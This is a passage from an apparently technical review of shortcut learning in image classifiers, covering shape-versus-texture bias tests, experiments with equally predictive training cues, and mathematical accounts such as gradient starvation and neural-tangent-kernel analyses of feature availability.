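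The two versions of ResNet-50 differ greatly despite having the same architecture, which shows that the architecture does not fix how much the network relies on local shape. The modern training procedure includes mixing pieces of different images and erasing random regions. A network trained this way has already learned to handle broken-up pictures, which may explain some of its advantage, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

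A larger problem is that the removals differed in strength. The researchers measured how much texture and shape survived each alteration, using simple statistics such as variation between nearby pixels and the similarity of edges. With settings almost identical to those in the main experiment, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the finer shuffle left all of the texture and 18% of the shape. The shuffle therefore removed much more shape than the filter removed texture, so a greater loss of accuracy with the shuffle is not surprising, whatever the network relies on.

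A loss of accuracy does not prove that a model relies too much on the removed cue, because even the best possible classifier would do worse after losing useful information. The comparison with people also shows that the standard ResNet-50 could not use most of the information left in the finely shuffled photographs, on which people kept 76% of their normal accuracy. But that network had never trained on shuffled photographs, and the best rule for classifying ordinary photographs may not work on shuffled ones.

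### Medical and satellite images

Style transfer between cats and elephants has no obvious equivalent for blood cells or farmland, but researchers can remove cues from any kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on five medical datasets and five satellite datasets, using the same basic training procedure. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the score on unaltered images:

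relative accuracy = (altered − chance) / (original − chance)

Removing colour lowered accuracy most consistently for medical images, except in a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Removing texture moderately affected the classification of blood cells and tissue slides, but had little effect on images of skin and retinas. Satellite classifiers lost much more accuracy without texture than classifiers of ordinary photographs did, and colour also mattered. Shuffling reduced accuracy less for medical and satellite images than for ordinary photographs.

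These differences make sense because stains give cells and tissue meaningful colours, and a field or a residential district has a repeating pattern rather than a characteristic outline. Since the architecture stayed the same, the results are good evidence that the images and the task help determine which cues a network uses. Reliance on texture is also not a fault in itself. A satellite classifier that recognises crops by the pattern of their rows may be using the same cue as the best possible classifier.

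Pretraining on unrelated photographs can also change which cues a network relies on for its final task. Satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy than those that weren't when the researchers removed texture or colour, and up to 7% more when they removed shape.

### Showing one cue at a time

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (March 2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the original conflict images. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

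This casts doubt on the human score of 95.9%. If people often cannot tell which texture an image contains, they may answer by shape because it is the only cue they can identify. That would also explain why people who were told to name the texture still tended to name the shape. The difficulty comes partly from the 16 classes. Kim and colleagues point out that boats and cars have distinctive outlines but plain metal surfaces. Style transfer also defines content and style by the features of a neural network, which need not match what people mean by shape and texture.

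Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, uses 20 classes. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For each class, the researchers collected 300 photographs and used software to separate the object from its background. They turned the objects in the shape classes into white contours on black, keeping the outline and the main lines inside it. For the texture classes, they cut patches of several sizes from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

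They also changed the scoring. The original test considers only 16 classes, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" because "rabbit" is not an option. Kim and colleagues rank all of ImageNet's classes by the network's scores and record the position of the correct one. If rᵢ is that position for image i, and there are N images, then

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for shapes and textures. A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 0.5 and a correct hundredth choice as 0.01. A network that recognises both shapes and textures will score high on both, whereas in a ratio like shape bias, one cue's share can rise only if the other's falls.

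| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the original conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

ResNet-50's strong preference for texture disappears, and it is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture. BagNet, which evaluates small patches separately, does well on texture and badly on shape, as expected. The CNNs that combine information from larger regions of the image tend to be more sensitive to shape and less to texture.

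The result in the last row is the best argument against treating shape bias as a measure of shape recognition. Strong adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 74%, but the network became worse at recognising shapes and less sensitive to texture. Researchers who used only the original test would have concluded that the network's vision had become more like that of people.

The new test takes its shape score from clocks and hourglasses and its texture score from strawberries and cheetahs, so nearly equal scores do not mean that ResNet-50 would weigh both cues equally in a photograph of a bird. Line drawings on a black background also differ greatly from ordinary photographs, although the CNNs recognised 46% of them at the first attempt.

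Kim and colleagues support their test by showing that it measures a stronger preference for shape in models trained with methods meant to encourage the use of shape. These effects were no longer statistically significant when they added classes without a distinctive shape or texture. This evidence also depends on the training methods working as intended, but training on stylised images made little or no difference to the use of global shape in the anagram test.

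Each image in REFINED-BIAS contains only one cue, so it measures a network's ability to recognise an object from that cue alone. It does not measure which cue the network prefers when cues conflict, or how much it relies on each cue in ordinary photographs.

### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues tried to solve the problem that one cue may be removed more strongly than another. Measurements of edges and fine detail cannot put two removals on the same scale. The researchers showed that moving a picture five pixels to the side greatly lowers its scores for preserved shape, although the object is just as easy to recognise. A fair comparison should instead measure how much information about the class each alteration destroys.

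Their Semantic Degradation Index estimates this loss without using any of the networks under test. Software describes each image with wavelets, mathematical patterns that record detail at different scales and positions. The researchers reduce these measurements to at most 512 numbers per image, then find the directions that best separate unaltered images of the 16 classes. Altered images go through the same calculation, using the directions already found.

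Images of different classes should be far apart in this description, and images of the same class close together. If B is the spread between class averages and W is the spread of images around their own class average, the separation is

J = B / W

and the index is

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

For example, if the separation is 2 for the original photographs and 1.5 after blurring, the damage is 0.25. A damage of zero means the classes remain as easy to separate as before.

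Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs using Burgert and colleagues' procedure. They blurred the photographs to reduce texture and warped them with a flexible grid to disrupt shape, varying the strength of both. They compared accuracy at strengths where blurring and warping did similar damage according to the index. All five CNNs, including ResNet-50, lost more of their accuracy after blurring than after warping. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

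Matching may not have caused the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. Before matching, they tested one representative setting of each alteration. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping, and three of the other four CNNs also did worse after blurring than after warping. For most of the networks, the result had already reversed before the index was used.

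Warping also reduces a network's accuracy much less than shuffling does. By the shape statistics that Burgert and colleagues introduced, the representative warp preserved only about 12% of the shape, compared with 18% for the finer shuffle. Yet in separate studies, ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under the warp and 28% under the shuffle. Differences between the two trained networks may account for some of this gap. But a warp also bends an eye or a wheel without cutting it up, so a network that depends on such parts can still detect them. The greater tolerance of warping is therefore compatible with strong reliance on local shape.

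Blurring weakens fine contours as well as fine surface texture, and in the representative setting it removed about a third of the measured shape. A network that recognised birds by the edge of the beak would therefore also perform worse on blurred images.

The index depends on its handcrafted features. A wavelet description records where each detail is, so moving a detail can count as damage even if the class remains obvious. Jiang and colleagues raise the same objection to the older shape measurements. If the index overstates the damage from warping, the comparison will pair a mild warp with a severe blur, and the networks will appear to rely more on texture than they do. The researchers also fit the description to the same 800 photographs they later alter. With up to 512 numbers for each photograph, the description may capture quirks of individual pictures, and losing those quirks would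 also count as damage.

Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar results with three other measures of class separation. They also state that their conclusions depend on the chosen alterations, models, dataset and features. They are right that researchers need to compare removals of equal strength, but there is no accepted measure of that strength. A description based on a trained network might track recognisable content better than wavelets do, but it would introduce that network's biases.

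This problem affects the comparison between CNNs and vision transformers less, because both received the same altered images. At the representative settings, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy after either alteration, while five CNNs kept an average of 68% after blurring and 72% after warping. The researchers also used the networks' features to predict brain activity in eight people who had looked at photographs. These predictions got worse when the networks received altered versions of the photographs, but less so for transformers, so the difference extends beyond the final label. The transformers were also trained differently, in some cases on other data, so the comparison does not show that architecture alone is responsible.

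### Local cues and part-for-whole shortcuts

Texture and local shape are both local cues, and none of the alterations separates them cleanly, because blurring also removes fine contours and shuffling also breaks up coarse patterns. Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues therefore disagree much more about which local cue the older CNNs need most than about whether those networks need local cues. Either answer is compatible with a part-for-whole shortcut, because either a part or a surface can stand in for the whole object.

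There is also fairly consistent evidence that these networks do not rely heavily on global shape. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. People kept 97%, yet they do not usually mistake a feather boa for a bird, so a high score on this test does not show that a viewer makes such errors. Recognising a bird from one piece of a photograph is useful, and is an error only when the rest of the image shows that the object is something else. Removing cues does not test that situation.

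Even when a network classifies a cue-conflict image by shape, it may be relying on local shape. Kim and colleagues compared, class by class, how well networks recognised shapes in conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. Success on the conflict images correlated mainly with success on line drawings, which preserve local contours, and not with success on silhouettes. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained to resist changes of style still respond mostly to local features.

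Shape bias also only weakly predicts whether a model uses the object or its surroundings, so a model that does well on cue-conflict images may still use context as a shortcut. Across the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, shape bias correlated at only 0.32 with reliance on the object over the background, compared with 0.76 for the anagram score.

Despite its faults, the conflict test is closer than the removal tests to the case of the boa, in which a familiar surface covers the wrong object. The resemblance is closest when the network has no class for the object's shape. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) still uses conflict images as a benchmark and includes this case. ResNet-50 classified 55% of images by texture when it had a class for the shape, and 70% when it did not. The figure for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, rose by about 15 percentage points.

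Errors on unfamiliar shapes are partly excusable, as "hummingbird" was for an empty feeder, because the right answer is not on the network's list.

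## Evidence from training sets where every cue is equally informative

A network may label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" because its learner favours texture, or because texture was the better predictor of the labels in its training photographs. Nobody has measured how well every cue in ImageNet predicts the label, so tests on networks trained on it cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers can instead build training images in which several cues predict the label equally well. If a network still relies on one of them, the preference must come from the learner and from how easily it can extract each cue.

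### Colour, shape and size

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to examine how flexibly people change their rule for sorting cards. Their images showed simple figures on a black background, and in training each class had its own colour, shape and size. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium-sized green ellipses and class 3 only large blue triangles. A network could classify every training image correctly using any one of these cues.

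The test images combined cues from different classes. If a network puts a small green triangle in class 1, it has used size to classify it. Class 2 would mean that it used colour, and class 3 that it used shape.

Scimeca and colleagues gave each network a separate accuracy for each cue. If there are K cues with L possible values each, there are Lᴷ combinations, and

accuracy for cue k = (1 / Lᴷ) × Σ P(the network's answer is the class that cue k indicates)

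where the sum runs over all the combinations. With three colours and three shapes, there are nine. A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour. It also scores 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape indicate the same class in three of the nine combinations. A network that followed colour in half of the other six and shape in the rest would score 66.7% for each.

The researchers trained a plain network without convolutions, a 20-layer CNN and a vision transformer on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each indicated the label. All three models relied on colour, with accuracies near 100%. The plain network and the transformer scored about 33.3% for every other cue, while the CNN used the other cues slightly more. The ranking of cues changed little over ten runs with different starting weights. When colour no longer indicated the class, the models relied on size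 instead.

This is direct evidence of inductive bias, but not of excess reliance. Shape and colour predict the label equally well in the training images, so a small green triangle has no correct label, and an optimal classifier could follow either cue. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order of preference among cues to the complexity of the rule that each cue requires.

### Ethnicity, gender and age

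A repeat of the experiment used UTKFace, a collection of more than 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two values, so every training face might be either a younger woman of one ethnicity or an older man of another. All three architectures favoured ethnicity, followed by gender and then age, although no cue dominated as colour had in the original experiment. A model may therefore use ethnicity when it coincides with the label in the training data, even if another cue would work just as well.

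Scimeca and colleagues conclude from this result and the preference for colour that networks favour skin colour. The experiment does not establish this, because ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features. The researchers also suspect that the networks used an unlabelled cue, because none of the three cues alone could account for the networks' perfect accuracy when all three agreed. The networks may instead have combined the cues. A network that took a majority vote would be right whenever all three agreed, and would score 75% on each cue separately.

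Cues are also harder to make equally predictive in photographs than in coloured figures. The age label may match the class every time, but someone just above the dividing age looks much like someone just below it. The pixels therefore indicate the age group less reliably than the label does, so a good classifier should give age less weight.

### Cues in an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network's preferences follow differences that exist before training. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets in which two of these cues each gave the label. They then froze each network and trained a decoder, a simple classifier, to identify a cue from the activations in the network's upper layers.

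When either colour or shape was enough to give the label in training, decoders extracted colour more accurately than shape. They extracted shape more accurately than texture when either of those cues was enough. The order was the same in untrained networks, where colour was the easiest cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture. In parts of AlexNet, shape was harder to decode after training than in an untrained copy of the network, so training had partly suppressed a cue that would have given the right answer every time.

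By contrast, the same two architectures mostly followed texture in the cue-conflict tests after training on ImageNet, so a preference for texture is not a fixed property of either design. The two experiments also used very different textures. Hermann and Lampinen's were fine patterns inside a figure, while style transfer covers the whole picture.

Decoding measures which information a network contains, not whether the network uses it, so Hermann and Lampinen also tested use directly, with strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which required the network to compare values with each other. The hard feature gave the right label 90% of the time. When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though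 it was less predictive.

### The area a cue covers

Part of colour's advantage may come from the number of pixels that carry it. Every pixel of a red square is red, but only the pixels near its corners and edges distinguish it from an ellipse of the same size. Wolff and Wolff, who had raised ResNet-50's shape bias by giving cue-conflict images white backgrounds, also examined the role of area in networks they trained themselves.

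In one study, researchers used three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles as features. Each class contained two of these features side by side, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and either one was enough to identify the class. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on five such classes, then showed it new pairs that combined features from different classes and recorded which feature determined the answer. They repeated this with different pairings until they could rank all ten features.

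The network relied most on the features that covered the most pixels. When the researchers made the largest features the smallest, the ranking reversed. When they controlled for area, they found no strong bias towards colour, shape or texture. The network also relied less on a feature if its colour varied between images, if it resembled another class's feature, or if it was missing from some of its class's training images.

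The claim that networks prefer colour is therefore too general. Scimeca and colleagues compared the colour and shape of a single figure, whereas Wolff and Wolff compared a coloured circle with a separate shape beside it. Each result holds for the arrangement tested. Other details of the drawings may also matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a later set of images, modelled on Hermann and Lampinen's but with simpler textures and with shapes in fixed orientations. These changes probably made the task slightly easier, although the researchers did not expect them to affect their results much.

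### Setting predictivity and availability separately

To measure excess reliance, researchers need imperfect cues, so that the best possible classifier weighs them in a definite way. Hermann and colleagues built data with such cues from two hidden numbers, the potential shortcut s and the core feature c. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign indicates the right class.

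The network never receives s and c themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = a_s · s · w_s + a_c · c · w_c

where w_s and w_c are fixed random patterns and a_s and a_c determine how strongly each pattern appears. Increasing a_s makes the shortcut more available because its pattern stands out more. It does not change how often the sign of s is right, so predictivity stays the same.

After training, the researchers tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of s and c. They calculated its reliance on the shortcut as

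reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(sᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(cᵢ)| )

where n is the number of combinations and ŷᵢ is 1 if the network assigns combination i to the positive class and 0 otherwise. A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The *shortcut bias* is then

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

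If the core feature is more predictive than the shortcut, the optimal classifier has a negative reliance score. A network that used both features equally would therefore have a positive bias, even though it did not favour the shortcut over the core feature.

Networks favoured the more available feature when both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. They favoured the shortcut even over a more predictive core feature when Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut available enough. The 50 avoidable errors in the feathers example could arise this way.

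With the training data held fixed, the bias grew as the researchers added layers to the network. It was small in linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit's output, such as replacing negative values with zero, and a single layer of these units was enough to produce a clear bias. A mathematical analysis of simplified networks shows the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks.

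Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing the core feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so a learner had to undo those layers to recover it. Networks again favoured the more available feature.

The same effect appeared in simple images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object carried one of the two features. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew, in line with Wolff and Wolff's results. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even if its colour was the less reliable cue.

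Architectures can differ in how they trade predictivity against availability. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a transformer with a plain network on strings of zeros and ones. The label depended on whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even, and both models had to learn which positions counted. Longer strings made this feature less available, and random errors in the labels made it less predictive.

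The transformer was less affected by the errors but learned poorly from long strings, even when they predicted the label perfectly. The plain network had the opposite strengths and kept improving as Paren added data. The agreement between architectures in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment may therefore not extend to harder cues. However, Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the plain network and was trained with different settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

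### Birds on land and water

Hermann and colleagues next used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines cut-out pictures of birds with backgrounds from other photographs. The task is to tell land birds from water birds. In the main experiment, the type of bird gave the right label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,200 images and tested it on birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds.

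As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on matching images and fell on mismatched ones. The optimal classifier changed far less. Suppose the background is right 90% of the time, the two classes are equally common, and the cues err independently. On a mismatched image, the bird then favours its class by 99 to 1, while the background favours the other class by 9 to 1. The combined odds are 11 to 1 for the bird's class, so the optimal classifier chooses that class.

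That calculation assumes that the classifier can identify the bird with certainty. If it could tell a land bird from a water bird only 80% of the time, the evidence from the bird would be only about 4 to 1, and following the background would be better. The network learned to distinguish many species from 1,200 pictures, so its knowledge of birds was surely imperfect. If the photographs show the birds clearly enough, the network failed to learn what it could have and relies too much on the background. That reliance is partly justified if some birds are too small or indistinct to identify.

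Changes to the images support an explanation based on availability. Networks identified more mismatched birds correctly when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. Adding noise to the background or removing its fine detail also increased reliance on the bird. The effects were similar when the researchers froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer, though pretraining appeared to help. Smiling also had too much influence on a network trained to predict whether someone had labelled the celebrity in a photograph "attractive".

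These results concern a context shortcut, not a part-for-whole one.

Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate outside specially built data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measure of availability rose as the shortcut matched the correct label more often. According to the same paper, land birds form the majority in Waterbirds, which gives networks another shortcut. Hermann and colleagues avoided this shortcut in their experiments on altered backgrounds by using equal numbers of each class.

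### People and networks learning the same objects

People also have strong preferences among cues. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories. Each object consisted of small coloured patches arranged in five straight segments, whose layout defined its shape. Both its shape and a second feature gave the category. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the colour and position of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object.

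Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw 300 training images for a second each and were told whether each answer was right. The test included images whose two features conflicted and images with only one of the features. The researchers ran the same tests on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and on an ideal learner, a statistical model that started with no preference and counted how often each feature occurred in each category.

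In four experiments, shape and a second feature each predicted the category perfectly. The ideal learner learned both. ResNet-50 learned something about shape in most of the experiments but relied more on the second feature in all four. People relied more on shape in the first three, where the second feature was patch position, segment colour or patch size. When only that feature indicated the category, they scored 20–24%, where guessing would give 20%. In the fourth experiment, the second feature was the colour of the whole object. Twelve people relied on shape and 13 on colour, and few combined the two.

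The researchers then removed the informative shape from 20% of the training images, which made the other feature more predictive than the shape. ResNet-50 relied almost exclusively on that other feature. People still relied on shape in the first three experiments, although the number who relied on the colour of the whole object rose to 18 out of 25.

Malhotra and colleagues also removed shape as a cue altogether. ResNet-50 learned all four of the remaining features, but people learned only two.

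| The only informative feature | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Colour and position of one patch | 17.5% |

Participants in a pilot study could locate a single patch accurately, so poor eyesight does not explain these failures. In another experiment, telling participants which feature mattered did not help much, even though the researchers also showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered more money. People still did no better than chance with one segment or one patch. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloads memory, since a person would have to remember several colours and compare them across many objects.

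Compared with the ideal learner, people relied too much on shape and the network relied too much on the other features. The network also showed perceptual bias because it sorted the objects by the colour of one segment, which a person who had learned them by shape would not expect.

The comparison is limited because the network went through 2,000 images repeatedly, while each person saw 300 and had a lifetime of experience with solid objects. The researchers tried to give the network similar experience by starting with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which encourage the use of outlines. This network made more use of shape, but it switched to the other feature when that became more predictive, even when they froze all but the last layer.

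The segment experiment is the closest of these studies to the feathers example, because a segment is one part of an object and the object's shape is the arrangement of all its parts. The network learned to use the segment's colour, and people did not. But a coloured bar is much simpler than a wing or a beak. FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset that *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses for another purpose, has 50 classes built from 26 bird parts and includes maps that mark each part's location. Researchers could use images like these to make the beak and the rest of the body equally informative in training, then swap the beaks in the test.

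### Pretrained models

Small networks and simple drawings may exaggerate these preferences. A model trained on millions of photographs might extract objects as easily as colours and textures. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using several pretrained models, including DINOv2, OpenCLIP and ConvNeXt. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its features.

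The researchers laid an artificial texture over each photograph in CIFAR-10. In one condition, the texture matched the object's class in every training image, so the object and the texture each predicted the label perfectly. In the test images, the texture and the object indicated different classes. The table shows the classifiers' answers at different texture strengths, averaged over six pretrained networks and a classifier that used the raw pixels.

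| Strength of the texture | Answers matching the object | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28.2% | 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 15.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 7.8% | 90.3% |

In a similar test with handwritten digits, 97.5% of answers matched the texture and 0.5% matched the digit. That average included two untrained networks.

Pretraining therefore did not prevent the classifiers from relying on texture. Although the cues predicted the label equally well in the training set, the frozen features indicated the texture far more reliably than the object, so a classifier that relied on the texture would make fewer errors during training. When the texture carried no information about the label, the classifiers named the object in only 57% of conflicting images at the standard strength of 0.35, but they were right on all the matching images when the texture matched the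 label. The experiment shows how a new classifier uses existing features, but does not establish which cues the pretrained models relied on in their original training.

Weakening the link between texture and label had a large effect. When the texture matched the class in only 75% of training images, 29.3% of answers to images whose texture and object conflicted matched the texture, and 44.9% matched the object.

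Park and colleagues also trained a small CNN and a ResNet-18 from start to finish. When the texture always matched the class during training, every answer to an image with conflicting cues followed the texture. When the texture carried no information about the class, only 6.8% of answers did, but one more pass through images with highly predictive textures raised that figure to 82.7%.

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tests a pretrained model for a colour preference without further training. The researchers collected web pictures of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable in various colours, such as purple lemons and yellow aubergines. A version of CLIP correctly identified 81% of the images in an ordinary fruit dataset, but 51% of the web pictures. It tended to mistake yellow aubergines for other yellow things, such as lemons.

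Pictures of purple lemons probably differ from ordinary fruit photographs in other ways, which may explain some of the drop. Colour also helps identify real fruit, since most lemons are yellow, so the test cannot separate the effect of how well colour predicts the label from the effect of how easily a model picks it up.

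## Mathematical explanations of why some features win

Experiments show that networks favour some features over others that predict the labels equally well. Several research teams have tried to derive these preferences from the mathematics of training. Their proofs cover much simpler networks than ResNet-50, and usually only two features, so how far each result applies to photographs depends on its assumptions.

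### Gradient starvation

During training, the gradient determines how far each image shifts the weights. For a task with two classes, developers usually use the logistic loss, which is the two-class form of a loss called cross-entropy. Let m be the image's *margin*, meaning the size of the network's output, counted as positive if it points to the correct class and negative if it does not. Then

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

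size of the gradient = 1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, the margin m is close to 0 and the gradient is 0.5. When m reaches 5, the gradient is about 0.0067, so the image has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence. If feathers alone produced that margin, the network then learns very little about the bird's body from a photograph of the whole bird. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

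Suppose a network trained on the invented bird photographs follows the feathers rule, with a margin of 5 on every photograph the rule gets right and −5 on the rest. The body is visible in 990 of the birds. The gradients from those photographs add up to 495 at the start of training, but only about 26 once the network follows the feathers rule. About 20 of that 26 comes from the 20 birds without visible feathers, because a wrong answer with a margin of −5 has a gradient of 0.993. Gradient starvation therefore slows the learning of the body but does not stop it while the network still gets these exceptions wrong. It is more severe if the shortcut has no exceptions, or if the network memorises them.

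Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. They assumed two classes, two features that overlap slightly across the training examples, and a penalty on large weights. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

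dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the stronger feature makes the network respond less to the weaker one. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem does not distinguish a feature that predicts the label well from one that is easy for the network to extract.

The researchers also trained a small network to separate two classes of points that required a curved boundary. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Training for longer did not help, and neither did several standard methods of preventing overfitting.

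The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalizes the square of the network's output, which discourages very large margins. In a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a ResNet-50 had to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. A variant of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 92%.

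In another test, the researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 24% to 68%. But because colour was the more reliable cue in training, the best possible classifier for the training distribution would have followed it. Spectral decoupling therefore prepared the network for different data rather than correcting an excessive reliance on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation may help when training and test data match, because it keeps a network from fitting weak features that could cause overfitting.

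### Availability multiplied by separation

Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for how availability trades off against predictivity. They analysed a two-layer network so wide that training it is equivalent to *kernel regression*, which predicts a new example's label from the labels of similar training examples. The network's architecture determines the measure of similarity, called the *neural tangent kernel*. The network builds its predictions from the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, which are basic patterns of output, and each pattern's *eigenvalue* determines how quickly the network learns it.

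They first worked out the eigenfunctions. A linear network has only one with a non-zero eigenvalue, a weighted sum of the two features. A ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero between its layers, has two in their approximation, the same sum and a curved function. They then calculated how much the shape of the network's predictions would change if one feature became slightly more available. In a linear network, both features always have the same effect. In a ReLU network, the effect is greater for the feature with the larger value of

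availability × separation

Separation is the distance from a class's average value of the feature to the midpoint between the classes, measured in within-class standard deviations. It determines predictivity because the feature indicates the correct class whenever an example falls on its own class's side of the midpoint. If the values follow a normal distribution, a predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of 1.28. The table shows how available a weaker shortcut must be to overtake a core feature with that predictivity.

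| Predictivity of the shortcut | Separation | Availability needed, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 times |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.90 times |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 times |

A shortcut that is right 85% of the time wins once it is about 24% more available than the competing feature. A model can start to rely too heavily on the shortcut before that point.

The proof assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The two features' effects also first differ at the ninth derivative, so the difference is tiny for small changes in availability. The theorem is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

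The proof for linear networks involves only one eigenfunction, so its rescaling can change the size of the predictions but not their shape. The measure ignores size, so equal effects do not show that a linear network weighs the features as the best possible classifier would.

### Simple rules and the space of weights

Scimeca and colleagues attribute their networks' preference for colour to the number of solutions that use it. When colour, shape, size and orientation each give the right label, many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly. If most of those settings use colour, training is likely to end at one of them.

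The argument relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Earlier theoretical work found that if someone chose a network's weights at random, the probability of obtaining a function f would have an approximate upper limit of

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000.

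Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers looked for the smallest version of a 20-layer CNN that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order closely matches the order in which networks prefer the cues.

The researchers also took networks that each used a particular cue, altered their weights by increasing amounts and retrained them on images in which all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had used shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour. The researchers then traced a path of nearly perfect solutions through the space of weights, from a network that used colour to one that used orientation. Colour remained the dominant cue until close to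 the end of the path.

These experiments support the idea that colour solutions occupy more of the space, but they do not fully explain why. Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity with one of the architectures whose preferences they wanted to explain, so the estimate partly measures how easily that architecture learns each cue. The formula also describes networks with random weights, not networks trained by following gradients. And it gives only an upper limit on how common a function can be, so complex functions must be rare, but some simple ones may be rare too.

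The account works best when several rules fit the data equally well. It does not by itself explain why a network would keep a simple rule, such as the feathers rule, that makes more mistakes than a complex one.

### The preference for large margins

Networks can rely on a shortcut even when another feature always gives the right label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear classifier in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). Each example was a list of 300 numbers: the correct label (+1 or −1), a shortcut (+10 or −10) whose sign matched the label in 90% of the training examples, and 298 numbers of random noise.

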